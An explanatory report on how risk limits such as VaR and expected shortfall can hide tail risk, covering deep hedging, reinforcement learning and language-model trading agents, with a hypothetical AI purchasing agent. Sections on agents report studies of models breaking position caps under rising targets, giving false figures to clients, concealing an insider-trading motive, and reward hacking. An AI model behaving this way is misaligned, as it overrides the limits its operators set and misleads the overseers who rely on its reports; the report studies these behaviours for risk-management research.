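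Judging hedging rules by cost alone can mislead as badly as judging them by average profit. Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Hedging Valuation Adjustment for Deep Hedging Policies under Market Frictions*, ranks rules by the reserve a bank would need for trading, funding and margin costs. Not hedging at all needs almost no reserve for trading costs, but its tail risk is 7 to 10.6 times that of a standard hedge. Sakuma therefore picks the cheapest rule whose 95% ES stays within a budget. At the loosest budget, 1.5 times the standard hedge's ES, the chosen rules went slightly over on new paths in two of three markets (1.504 and 1.519 times). The excess is small, but this kind of error is predictable, because choosing the cheapest rule that passes favours rules whose risk the first sample understated by chance.

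Cherrat, Kazdaghli and Kerenidis (2026), in *Distributional Deep Hedging*, train a network to estimate the whole distribution of profits and losses, and apply the risk measure afterwards. A desk could then examine the same hedge at several ES levels without retraining for each. The method does not reduce the sampling needed to learn the tail. Cherrat et al. estimate that ES over the worst 1% takes 100 times as many samples as a plain average, because only one outcome in a hundred counts towards it.

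### How a learning agent gets a risk limit

Deep hedging is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, acts in repeated runs and an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to raise its average reward. To impose a risk limit, the programmer records a separate cost for each run, such as money lost or energy used. The algorithm then has to

maximise E[reward], subject to P(cost > ℓ) ≤ ε.

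With ε = 1%, this is a 99% VaR limit of ℓ. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) compares several ways of enforcing it. Some algorithms subtract a penalty from the reward and increase the penalty while breaches remain too frequent. Others change the agent's behaviour in small steps, choosing each step to raise the reward without taking the estimated risk over the limit. If the risk is already over the limit, they choose the next step only to reduce it.

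Both approaches need an estimate of the risk from a batch of runs. The most direct estimate is the fraction of runs whose cost exceeded ℓ. As in a bank's backtest, the size of a breach makes no difference. Once a run is certain to exceed the limit, further losses in it do not affect the constraint, so training can leave the worst states unprotected, as in Basak and Shapiro's model. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, give this as a reason to optimise ES instead of a single VaR level.

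### Ten runs in a thousand

The drawback of ES is that its estimate relies on few paths. In a batch of 1,000, the 99% ES is the average of the ten largest losses. A simple count of breaches is just as uncertain. If the true breach rate is 1%, the standard error of the count is about 31% of its expected value, so a batch could easily show a rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

In one experiment by Luo and Delage, an agent had to cross a maze. It lost a point for each step and gained ten for reaching the goal. The shortest route crossed a square whose reward averaged −1 with a standard deviation of 30, and a longer route avoided that square. The objective was ES over the worst 10% of runs. The algorithm updated the agent after every 20 runs, so the standard method learned from two runs in each batch and discarded the other 18. It never learned a reasonable route. Early in training the worst runs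 all scored the same, presumably because they ran out of time, so they gave the algorithm no information about which behaviour was better. Luo and Delage added a second term that uses every run, and their agent soon settled on the longer, safe route.

Some events may not appear in training. If an event has probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that none of N runs includes it is (1 − p)^N.

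| Chance of the event in one run | Chance that 1,000 runs never include it | Chance that 400,000 runs never include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 0.1% | 37% | almost zero |
| 0.01% | 90% | almost zero |
| 0.001% | 99% | 2% |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 67% |

If an event has probability p in each run, training needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. For a probability of 0.1%, that is 3,000 runs, which is easy in a simulator but may be impossible for an agent that learns from real transactions.

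Even if the training data includes the event, most batches may not. With 400,000 paths in batches of 1,000, an event with a probability of 0.01% appears about 40 times, in roughly one batch out of ten. In the remaining batches, selling protection against it looks like riskless profit. These errors can average out over a long enough training run if the simulator gives the event the right probability. If the simulator gives it zero probability, adding paths will not help. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026) addresses the related problem that the market may change after training.

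### A limit based on the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid the shortage of tail samples by estimating only the average cost μ and its standard deviation σ, to which every run contributes. Cantelli's inequality gives the highest probability with which any distribution with that mean and standard deviation can exceed ℓ. Keeping that probability at or below ε requires

μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ ℓ.

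For ε = 2%, the square root is 7, so the limit must lie at least seven standard deviations above the average cost, compared with about two under a normal distribution.

They tested the method, Canary, on three simulated tasks with a 2% limit on breaches: a four-legged robot moving on a limited battery (EcoAnt), a robot avoiding hazards on its way to a target (PointGoal), and an agent crossing a frozen lake (IcyLake). The table shows how often runs exceeded the cost limit in the second half of training, averaged over 30 repetitions.

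| Method | What it limits | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | mean and variance | 0.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | ES | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| CPPO | ES | 4.8% | 4.5% | 35.4% |
| CPO | breach count | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| PPO | nothing | 69.4% | 51.2% | 30.8% |

In theory, any agent that meets an ES limit also meets the VaR limit at the same level. But the two ES methods broke the 2% limit in several cases because they had to estimate ES from few runs. Canary stayed within the limit on average in all three tasks, and in at least 87% of the repetitions of each. The tradeoff was a lower reward. On EcoAnt it earned 81, compared with 203 for the method that counts breaches and 1,321 with no limit.

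The results also show that assuming a normal distribution can badly underestimate how often a limit is breached. On EcoAnt, Canary's limit was about six standard deviations above the average cost. If costs were normally distributed, roughly one run in a billion would breach that limit, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

Canary's constraint also helps with hidden tail risk, because a large loss raises the variance however rare it is. The put seller's position has a standard deviation of about $107,000 a day. At ε = 1% the square root is 9.95, so the constraint would allow the position only if the limit were at least $1.06 million. Like the squared-loss limit, it also restrains a trader who makes the loss rarer and larger.

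This depends on measuring the variance correctly. Canary's estimates are stable only when ordinary runs carry information about cost, as a robot's energy use does. The put seller's ordinary days are all alike, so in the 29% of 250-day records that contain no failure, the measured variance is zero and the constraint would allow any number of these positions.

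## Language-model trading agents

A language-model trading agent reads prices and news, writes down a view of the market and places orders. Most of these agents run on a general-purpose model that was not trained to make trading profits, and they get their goal and limits from written instructions. The hedging networks, by contrast, learned from a risk measure over many thousands of simulated paths. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 studies in and around the field, 80 of which tested an agent's trades on past prices, in a simulation or in a live market. Six leading models traded real money in Alpha Arena, a public contest in cryptocurrency derivatives, and most of them lost money over its short season, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

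An agent could earn steady profits and keep its VaR low by selling insurance against crashes, as a human trader could. But when researchers gave language models options trading accounts, the models' results resembled those of people who buy such insurance.

### Eight models with option accounts

In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated accounts and replayed the markets of 2025. In one task, the agent had $50,000 to bet on companies' earnings announcements. In another, it had $100,000 to trade short-lived options on an S&P 500 fund, with every position closed by the end of the day. In a third, it held 10,000 shares of a company or fund all year and either hedged them or sold options against them for income. A program outside the model checked every order against margin and position rules. In the same-day task, the program rejected between 7.0% and 66.1% of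 orders, depending on the model.

The earnings and same-day tasks consist of separate episodes, so it is possible to count the extreme ones.

| | Earnings announcements | Same-day trading |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per model | 90 to 96 | 102 |
| Models with a negative median return | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Extreme gains, all models | 14 | 24 |
| Extreme losses, all models | 3 | 2 |
| Average cost of time decay per episode | $625 to $3,108 | $98 to $271 |

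Option buyers bear time decay, the value an option loses as its expiry date approaches. The agents typically lost a little and occasionally gained a lot. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, lost 3.2% in its median same-day session but made 0.14% on average because of ten extreme gains. Lo's simulated put seller had the opposite record of frequent gains and rare large losses.

This is weak evidence that the precedent of the trading desks does not apply to agents, mainly because the rules determined much of the result. In these two tasks the agents could buy options, or combine a sold option with a bought one that capped the loss. They could not sell uncovered puts, so they could not take the put seller's position. The settings also have no VaR limit. They cap the number of contracts or positions, the money in a trade and the loss in a day, so an agent gains nothing by moving its losses to where VaR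 would miss them. Nobody had trained the models on trading profit, so they had never been rewarded for steady gains.

The sample also contained no crash. In the 102 same-day sessions, the fund's worst fall was 3.5% and its best gain was 9.8%, which may account for several of the extreme gains. If the chance of a crash is 0.5% on any given day, a sample of 102 sessions will contain no crash about 60% of the time. Testing more models does not make the sample more likely to include one, since they all trade the same sessions.

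The income version of the year-long task came closer to a fair test, because it allowed agents to sell puts if they kept enough cash to pay for the shares. The agents sold no puts, only calls on shares they already owned. This may not show restraint, because another rule capped the portfolio's overall sensitivity to the share price at the level of the shares alone. A sold put adds to that sensitivity, so the cap left little room for one.

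Agents instructed to hedge bought protection. For seven of the eight models, this reduced the maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a previous peak) by an average of 1.5 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. All eight earned less than they would have by holding the shares. GPT-5.6-Terra got the largest reduction and gave up 13.7 points of return for it. The written instructions seem to have mattered a great deal, since an agent aiming only for return would have had little reason to keep paying for protection.

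Luo and colleagues also withheld information from three of the models. When the agents had no record of their own positions and cash, their average maximum drawdown in the same-day task rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, with an increase for each model. They made about half as many trades, so overtrading does not explain the increase. An agent without this record has no good way to decide which positions to close. Removing the written task rules left the drawdown almost unchanged at 4.5%, perhaps because the outside program still checked orders.

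False records can do similar damage. In Ren and colleagues' *TradeTrap* experiment, small changes to an agent's ledger and other components led to extreme concentration and large drawdowns without setting off the risk controls. UBS's managers had a comparable problem when their reports showed a partly hedged slice as a position of zero.

Luo and colleagues conclude that a program outside the model should enforce hard limits on every order, including the maximum loss per trade and the portfolio's VaR. Of these two limits, only the cap on losses would stop the put seller.

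### Portfolios that passed in a calm year

Ordinary portfolios can also look safer than they are. *PortBench* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) had ten models manage portfolios of shares, bonds, commodities, property, cryptocurrency and cash for a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor, each with a limit on drawdowns. In 2024, when markets rose, all 30 portfolios stayed within their limits.

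The same models then traded through three past periods of stress: the Chinese market shock of 2015, the COVID crash of 2020 and the decline of 2022. Every model failed the conservative investor's drawdown test in at least one period. Nine of the ten passed the balanced investor's test in all three, and all ten passed the aggressive investor's. Among the balanced portfolios, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's had the smallest drawdown in 2024, at 6.6%, and the largest in the COVID crash, at 22.2%.

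A risk manager who had seen only the 2024 results would have chosen the wrong model for a crash, much as five years of rising prices misled UBS. But the models could not sell options, and a portfolio of shares can fall in a crash even when no one has hidden its risk. The failures may understate the problem, since the models' training data probably included accounts of all three periods.

Zhao and colleagues also found that models put too much money into assets that move together. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes a more extreme case in a test system called TradeArena. A model proposes how much of the portfolio to put in each asset, and a separate risk layer cuts the proposal to fit the limits. With 51 American stocks to choose from, GPT-5.5 repeatedly proposed positions worth 160% of the portfolio in two classes of Alphabet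 shares, whose hourly returns had a correlation of 0.994. The risk layer cut the pair to less than 11% of the portfolio.

The model's written reasons treated each stock as a separate opportunity and rarely mentioned diversification. This looks like an honest mistake, and the order showed the whole position. VaR would work well here because the correlation is clear in the price history. A cap on each stock would work less well, since TradeArena's 8% cap would allow up to 16% in Alphabet across its two listed share classes if no other limit applied.

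### Targets that no permitted trade can meet

An agent under pressure to perform may simply break a limit. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models on 828 cases in which an agent acts as a portfolio manager, market maker, financial adviser, recruiter or online platform. Overall violation rates ranged from 8.5% for GLM-5 to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

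A violation was an action that broke the rule being tested, such as a holding above a fund's cap, a wage below the legal minimum, a hidden fee, or the use of private data without permission. In most cases a program checked the numbers in the agent's order, and another language model judged the cases that depended on wording. If the agent did nothing, the case counted as neither a violation nor compliance. Only 12% of the cases involved portfolio management, so the overall rates are weak evidence about risk limits.

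In the more informative cases, which involved position limits, the agent managed a fund with a cap on any single high-risk asset, typically 20%, and the researchers varied the source of the pressure. In a longer test, the return target rose every ten periods.

| Model | Only a return target | The user asks for a breach | Another person presses for one | Periods 11–20, after the target rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
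| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% | 20% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% | 90% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 81% | 100% |

Every model refused when the user openly asked it to break the cap, but two models broke it more than nine times out of ten when given only a return target. A request to break a rule may draw the model's attention to the rule, while a target may draw it elsewhere. The pattern reversed for the minimum-wage rule, which the models broke far more often when the user asked them to (44% to 100% of the time) than when nobody did (0% to 25%).

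In the longer test, no model broke the cap during the first ten periods. Then the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, and the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. In matched runs with a fixed target, the rate stayed at zero. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had almost never broken the cap in the single cases, but after the target rose they broke it in at least 90% of decisions. Both kept to the minimum wage when a similar test pushed the cost target below it, so a model that keeps to one limit under pressure may still break another.

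Growth targets also conflicted with risk limits at UBS, but the CDO desk could grow by holding super-senior slices, which used almost none of its VaR limit. Ling and colleagues' agents had no comparable asset to buy, so they could only miss the target or break the rule. Such a breach is also easy to stop, since a program can refuse the order. The experiment supports the idea that targets push agents against their limits, but it doesn't show whether an agent would choose a position with hidden tail risk if one were available.

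### What agents write and what they order

An agent's written explanation is a poor guide to whether it has respected a limit. *ReguSim* (2026) records an agent's reasoning separately from the orders it attempts. A trading agent may correctly mention a restriction on reselling shares and then sell them anyway. Ren and colleagues report that citing the rules did not make the orders compliant. A low rejection rate can also mislead, since some agents have few orders rejected only because they trade little.

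Some of Xue's results are more encouraging. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether, and after each decision they could receive a report of what the risk layer had cut. When the reports were true, all five models' decisions moved closer to what the layer would allow. The layer intervened every week early in the year and in 69% to 77% of weeks by the last quarter, so the models still exceeded the limits most of the time.

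Other runs used invented reports with the same headings as the true ones. The models could then sound aware of risk while their proposals drifted away from the real limits. Late in the year, the risk layer changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions by an average of 44% of the portfolio, compared with 24% under true reports. Kimi K2.5 did slightly better with the invented reports than with the true ones. The finding therefore applies to agents with false information about their limits, though not to every model.

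Xue also sent three models false warnings of serious violations, and all three reduced their positions. The effect on returns is hard to judge from so few runs. Under true reports, Gemini lost 31% in the main comparison and 20% in the baseline for the false-warning test. The reaction matters more here, because an agent that cuts its positions when a report shows high risk may hold more when a report shows none, and a put seller's VaR report would show none on most days.

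None of these agents seems to have set out to deceive anyone. The best-known case of a trading agent doing so is a 2023 simulation by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure to perform and received an illegal insider tip. Ren and colleagues recount that the model used the tip in most runs and seldom told its manager its real reason for the trade. A strong instruction not to trade illegally reduced the rate of illegal trades to nearly zero. The model concealed its reason for a trade rather than the size of a possible loss, but a risk manager who relied on its account would still have been misled.

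Later tests of related behaviour give mixed results. In some of Ling and colleagues' cases, an adviser's client mentions a competitor's higher return. The eight models gave false figures in 31% to 71% of these cases, though nobody asked them to lie. Yet when they wrote reports on a fund they managed, they played down bad news in at most 4% of cases. The second result is less certain, because the model that judged the wording tended to miss this kind of understatement.

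GPT-4's behaviour in 2023 is also a poor basis for predicting what another model will do, because models differ widely. Across all the deception cases in the same test, which include hidden fees and missing disclosures, Ling and colleagues found violation rates from 7.0% for GLM-5 to 28.1% for o3-mini. Even among OpenAI's models, the rate was 14.3% for GPT-5.4 and 26.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. These rates measure deception of clients, not hidden tail risk, which an honest model could still build up by selling puts in good faith.

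### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an agent to maximise return under a binding VaR limit, in a market that offers small steady gains with rare large losses. No published study appears to have done this with a language model, although the components for such a test exist. Ren and colleagues describe several models trained on trading rewards. One, Alpha-R1, learns from realised portfolio returns which stock-picking signals to use. *LiveOption* has option prices, margin rules and a program that checks orders. Researchers could replace its ban on selling uncovered options with a VaR limit and train the agents on profit.

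The experiment needs to compare versions of the same agent trading without a risk limit, under a 99% VaR limit, and under a cap on its loss if the market fell by 20%. Adding an untrained copy under the VaR limit would show how much the training contributed. If agents respond to VaR limits as trading desks did before 2008, the trained agent with the VaR limit should sell far more crash insurance per dollar of VaR than the others, especially when buyers pay more than the fair price.

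Researchers should judge the agents by their positions rather than their profits, because a year of trading often includes no crash. Revaluing every portfolio for a 20% market fall would expose sold puts on the first day, even if the agent sold them by mistake.

The way the simulator handles bankruptcy could determine the result. If an account starts with $100,000 and the simulator closes it when the money runs out, the agent has limited liability, because training counts a loss of $1.5 million as a loss of $100,000. Suppose the position that earns $10,000 on most days and loses $1.5 million on the rest fails on 0.9% of days, still too rarely for a 99% VaR to register. It loses an average of $3,590 a day (0.991 × $10,000 − 0.009 × $1,500,000), but in the simulator it appears to gain $9,010. Strict margin rules would keep so large a position out of so small an account, but any loss beyond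 the account's value would have the same effect on training. To separate the effect of the VaR limit from that of limited liability, researchers would need to count the full loss against the agent in some runs.

Intent would be harder to measure. Before each trade, the researchers could ask the agent how much it would lose if the market fell 20%. An agent that gives roughly the right figure and sells the puts anyway understands the risk, while one that gives a figure near zero may be making AIG's mistake. The researchers would need to check these answers, because training on profit also shapes what a model writes about its reasons. They could tell the agent in some runs that a risk manager will see its answer. If it gives a much lower figure in those runs while holding the same positions, it is probably hiding the risk.

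## A worked case of an AI purchasing agent

Suppose a manufacturer lets an AI agent arrange the supply of 40 components. (The case and its figures are hypothetical.) The agent must save as much money as possible while keeping weekly losses below $1 million in 99% of weeks, which is a 99% weekly VaR limit of $1 million. For each component, it can pay $25,000 a week for insurance against a failed delivery or leave the contract uninsured. Each week, an uninsured contract has a 0.4% chance of a failure that stops production and costs $5 million.

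### Forty contracts through one port

An uninsured contract gains $5,000 a week on average ($25,000 − 0.4% × $5 million), so the agent takes on as many as the limit allows. If suppliers fail independently, it can take on only two. With two contracts, the chance of at least one failure in a week is 0.8%. A third raises it to 1.2%, which is over the limit.

Now suppose all 40 suppliers ship through one port and fail only when the port closes. The chance of a loss is 0.4% whether the agent signs one uninsured contract or 40. With 40, the company saves $1 million in an ordinary week and loses $199 million when the port closes. The 99% VaR shows no loss because the chance of one is below 1%.

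An agent that can choose between local and port suppliers at the same price will choose the port suppliers, because that raises its average weekly gain from $10,000 to $200,000. It could split the contracts between two ports, with a 0.8% chance that at least one closes, but would gain nothing by doing so, and adding a third port would break the limit. The limit encourages concentration even when the agent is honest and knows every probability.

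### A losing bet with a clean record

If insuring a contract costs only $15,000 a week, leaving it uninsured loses $5,000 a week on average. An agent that maximised the true average would insure every contract. But the company can't observe the true average, so it judges the agent on a 26-week record, and there is a 90% chance (0.996²⁶) that the port never closes in that time. If the port stays open, an agent that left all 40 contracts uninsured would show savings of $15.6 million, although its expected result was a loss of $5.2 million.

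Testing more agents makes a bad choice more likely, even if neither the company nor any agent aims to take more risk. Suppose the company tries several versions and keeps the one with the best record. If one version skips the insurance, it has a 90% chance of a clean record, and the company will probably keep it. If two versions skip the insurance and use different ports, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 99%.

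Language models show a related pattern when a program generates many answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), taking the best of n answers first helps and then hurts if correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. For normally distributed scores, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

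n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If correct answers average one point more and the wrong answers' standard deviation is 0.25 larger, the turning point is about 3,000 answers. If it is 0.5 larger, the turning point is about seven.

### Changing one cause at a time

The table starts from the port suppliers and the VaR limit, and assumes that the company has $50 million of capital.

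| What changes | Uninsured contracts | True average result per week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: insurance costs $25,000 and the agent knows the probabilities | 40 | +$200,000 |
| Objective: the agent maximises the growth rate of the company's capital | 2 | +$10,000 |
| Available actions: only suppliers that fail independently | 2 | +$10,000 |
| What the measure omits: a $1 million limit on 97.5% expected shortfall replaces VaR | 1 | +$5,000 |
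| Purpose: the agent also avoids any loss above a tenth of capital | 1 | +$5,000 |
| Price: insurance costs $15,000 and the agent knows the probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Training data: insurance costs $15,000 and the agent learns from 26 weeks without a closure | 40 | −$200,000 |

At the original price, changing any one of the objective, the actions, the measure or the agent's reading of the limit prevents the enormous position. None of the four has to be faulty by itself. Maximising average savings is a sensible goal for small purchases, and the VaR limit works well when suppliers fail independently.

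Bad data cause a different problem, because the company then loses money on average as well as risking ruin. Expected shortfall would not help an agent that learns from the clean record, since the average of the worst 2.5% of those weeks is a gain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that training on a finite sample changes the objective. The agent learns to do well on the 26 weeks it has, which is a different task from doing well in future weeks.

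### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that people can no longer rely on a measure once they make it their target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark, about monetary policy, in 1975. Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular in the 1990s. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) formalizes it by writing the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and examines what happens to G as M rises.

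In the benign case, M becomes less and less informative about G, but G keeps improving. In the weak case, G stops short of its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The purchasing agent with the $15,000 saving resembles the strong case. Each uninsured contract adds $15,000 a week to the recorded savings but lowers the true average by $5,000, a discrepancy of $20,000. Going from one contract to 40 raises the measure from $15,000 to $600,000 and lowers the true result from −$5,000 to −$200,000.

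Majka and El-Mhamdi find the benign case when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. A heavy-tailed discrepancy, in which extreme values are fairly common, can do more harm. It produces the weak case if it is independent of a light-tailed goal, and the strong case in an example where large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal. In that example, a lighter tail made the goal fall faster, so the weight of the tail does not reliably predict the harm by itself. How the discrepancy relates to the goal also matters, and in the purchasing case the same contract creates both.

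*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors in the training of language models. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a second model, the reward model, minus a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of the old and new behaviour. Suppose that once in a trillion times, the original model gives a response whose score is a million points too high. If training makes it give that response 1% of the time, the average score rises by 10,000 and the divergence by only about 0.2, but the model is no more useful than before.

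This works because extreme errors, though rare, are not rare enough to prevent it. If the chance of an error of size x shrank like e⁻ˣ (a light tail), the same change would require a divergence of about 10,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that real improvement is possible when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true goal.

The two reward models they examined seemed to have light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also treats common open reward models as roughly light-tailed and adds heavy-tailed errors artificially to test a different penalty. There is little evidence so far that heavy-tailed errors are common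 in current reward models.

The purchasing agent's error is a steady $20,000 per contract, and the extreme values are in losses that the record leaves out. Twenty-six weeks of identical savings have no tail, so an engineer who checked the tail of the recorded rewards would find nothing wrong.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can work out in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. That point is easy to find in the purchasing case only because the probabilities are invented. Maier and colleagues also call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI, to avoid losing control of it. The purchasing case supports a much narrower conclusion, that a company should cap the size of positions whose risk it can't measure.

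### An agent with no bonus

Training and selection can have some of the same effects on an AI agent as pay has on a trader, even though the agent collects no bonus and has no career or savings to protect.

| | Trader with a bonus | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| A quiet half-year | Profit raises the bonus | High scores reinforce the behaviour |
| A loss during that time | Bonus falls to zero, and the trader may lose the job | Counts in full, unless the run stops when the money runs out |
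| A loss afterwards | Does not directly reduce a bonus already paid | Does not affect training that has already ended |
| Reason for caution | Future pay and reputation | Future rewards, if the objective includes them |

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can acquire limited liability without any pay. In its example, an assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The average rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. But if the user's satisfaction is at 10 and the conversation ends when it reaches zero, the agent can't lose more than 10. With one reply left, this cap changes the averages to 1, 8 and 9, so the agent chooses the very detailed answer.

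The same rule can also make an agent careful, because it loses all later rewards if its run ends early. Suppose the purchasing agent's run ends if it loses its $1 million account, and its other purchases save $200,000 a week, which it passes on to the company. Leaving one contract uninsured saves $15,000 but loses the company money on average. Before counting later rewards, the agent gains about $10,000 a week by doing so, since only $1 million of the loss counts for it. But a failure would also forfeit $200,000 for every week left, so the agent buys insurance for roughly the first half of a 26-week run and goes without it for the rest.

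Training on rewards also seems to make language models more likely to exploit a flawed score, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, including one in which a salesperson can reach a quota only by logging an invalid sale. It compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the later model in each pair exploited the score 32% to 170% more often.

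Thaman (2026) found a larger gap in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* between two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning took illegitimate shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Across 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rate ranged from 0% to 13.9%, so training on rewards does not always lead to frequent cheating.

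An agent also doesn't need training on the particular task to behave this way. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models earned high visible rewards in simple test worlds while doing poorly on hidden safety goals. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the task. These experiments mostly measure broken or evaded rules, whereas the purchasing agent obeys its limit exactly, so they support the comparison with bankers only indirectly.

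### Reading its reasons and telling it the purpose

A company can inspect an agent's records more thoroughly than a trader's thoughts. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as purchasing assistants. An environmental rule covered large orders, and certified suppliers cost almost twice as much as the others. The models' stated reasons mentioned the rule in 96% of the 6,743 orders that broke it. Two of the four most compliant models had the highest share of violations with no mention of the rule, so a company can't assume that a compliant model is easy to audit.

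Thaman found explicit reasoning about the shortcut in 72% of the episodes he classed as reward hacking, often framed as ordinary problem-solving. The purchasing agent could be completely open and still cause the loss, because its log would correctly record that each contract saves money and that the portfolio is within the limit. An auditor needs to list the 40 suppliers and check what they have in common, which takes a few minutes if the company has recorded their shipping routes.

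The company could also tell the agent to avoid any loss that threatens the company's survival. This should help, but Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that the wording matters. Ten of the twelve models always complied when told that the state "requires" certified suppliers. Adding that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400 reduced compliance from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4, though five models still complied every time. Some models seem to have treated the fine as an expense they could choose to incur. Similarly, if a loss limit applies in "99% of weeks", an agent might treat the remaining 1% as an allowance for larger losses.

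Pressure can also lead models to break a rule. With a vaguer rule and a small fine, a message about an urgent deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, fully restored compliance in only one model. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had more success naming the exact trick to avoid, which almost eliminated invalid sales, but they warn that developers won't know every trick in advance. Likewise, a company could forbid 40 uninsured contracts through the port only if it had thought of that risk.

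Tests of whether an agent obeys its limits can miss this problem. Ling and colleagues found the highest violation rates where the goal conflicted directly with a threshold, such as a wage floor or a price ceiling. Adding port contracts raises the purchasing agent's savings without bringing it closer to the VaR limit, so it would have no violations on record until the port closed.

### Many copies of one model

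A large company may run many copies of the same agent. Suppose 40 divisions each have one, and each copy leaves one contract uninsured, all through the same port. Every division is within its limit, and the VaR for the whole company also shows no loss, because the chance of one is still only 0.4%.

A test in *EAIR* (2026) has the same structure on a smaller scale. A customer opens five support tickets and asks a different agent for compensation in each. Each agent may pay up to $20, so together they can pay $100. Company policy caps the total per customer, but no software enforces the cap.

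Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, calculate what happens as the number of agents grows. If a shared event with probability p costs each agent M, and each agent's other losses are independent with an average of μ, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ,

where τ is the confidence level and p is no larger than 1 − τ. Savings count as a negative loss, so for one port contract each, M = $5 million, p = 0.4%, τ = 97.5% and μ = −$25,000. The result is $775,000 per agent, whether there are a hundred agents or a million. If the contracts fail independently, it approaches a gain of $5,000 per agent.

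In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the result doubles when agents also move their behaviour halfway towards that of their peers. Copying alone raises the average loss but adds no lasting tail risk, unless agents copy one another more in bad times. The model shows how a shared exposure would matter, but its parameters are illustrative, and it does not measure how often real agents share one.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value. The remainder was correlated across models, and more strongly between more capable ones. Averaging over any number of models would remove only about half of the remainder's variance. The sample is small, because the 21 pairs compared come from seven models.

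In a simulated market, adding language-model traders that behaved similarly brought the price closer to the true value when their information was right. But when every trader received the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. If a shared news service wrongly reported that the port was safe, many purchasing agents might drop their insurance in the same week.

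One possible remedy is to use several models. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends this for a system of 21 portfolio-building agents, whose shared errors could turn apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It also recommends adding conventional programs that do not depend on a language model. Ross and colleagues found that models from the same provider were not significantly more correlated than models from different providers, so switching providers may help less than expected.

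In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend using one algorithm for all decisions of the same kind. They argue that a single program combining many different algorithms can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. Such a program might well estimate the port's risk more accurately, but it would not protect the company if it still sent every contract through the same port.

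### Safeguards on the same contracts

The next table compares 40 uninsured contracts that all go through one port with 40 that fail independently. Each contract saves the original $25,000. In the independent portfolio, only one supplier uses the port.

| | All through one port | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss in a week | 0.4% | 14.8% |
| 99% VaR | none (a gain of $1 million) | $9 million |
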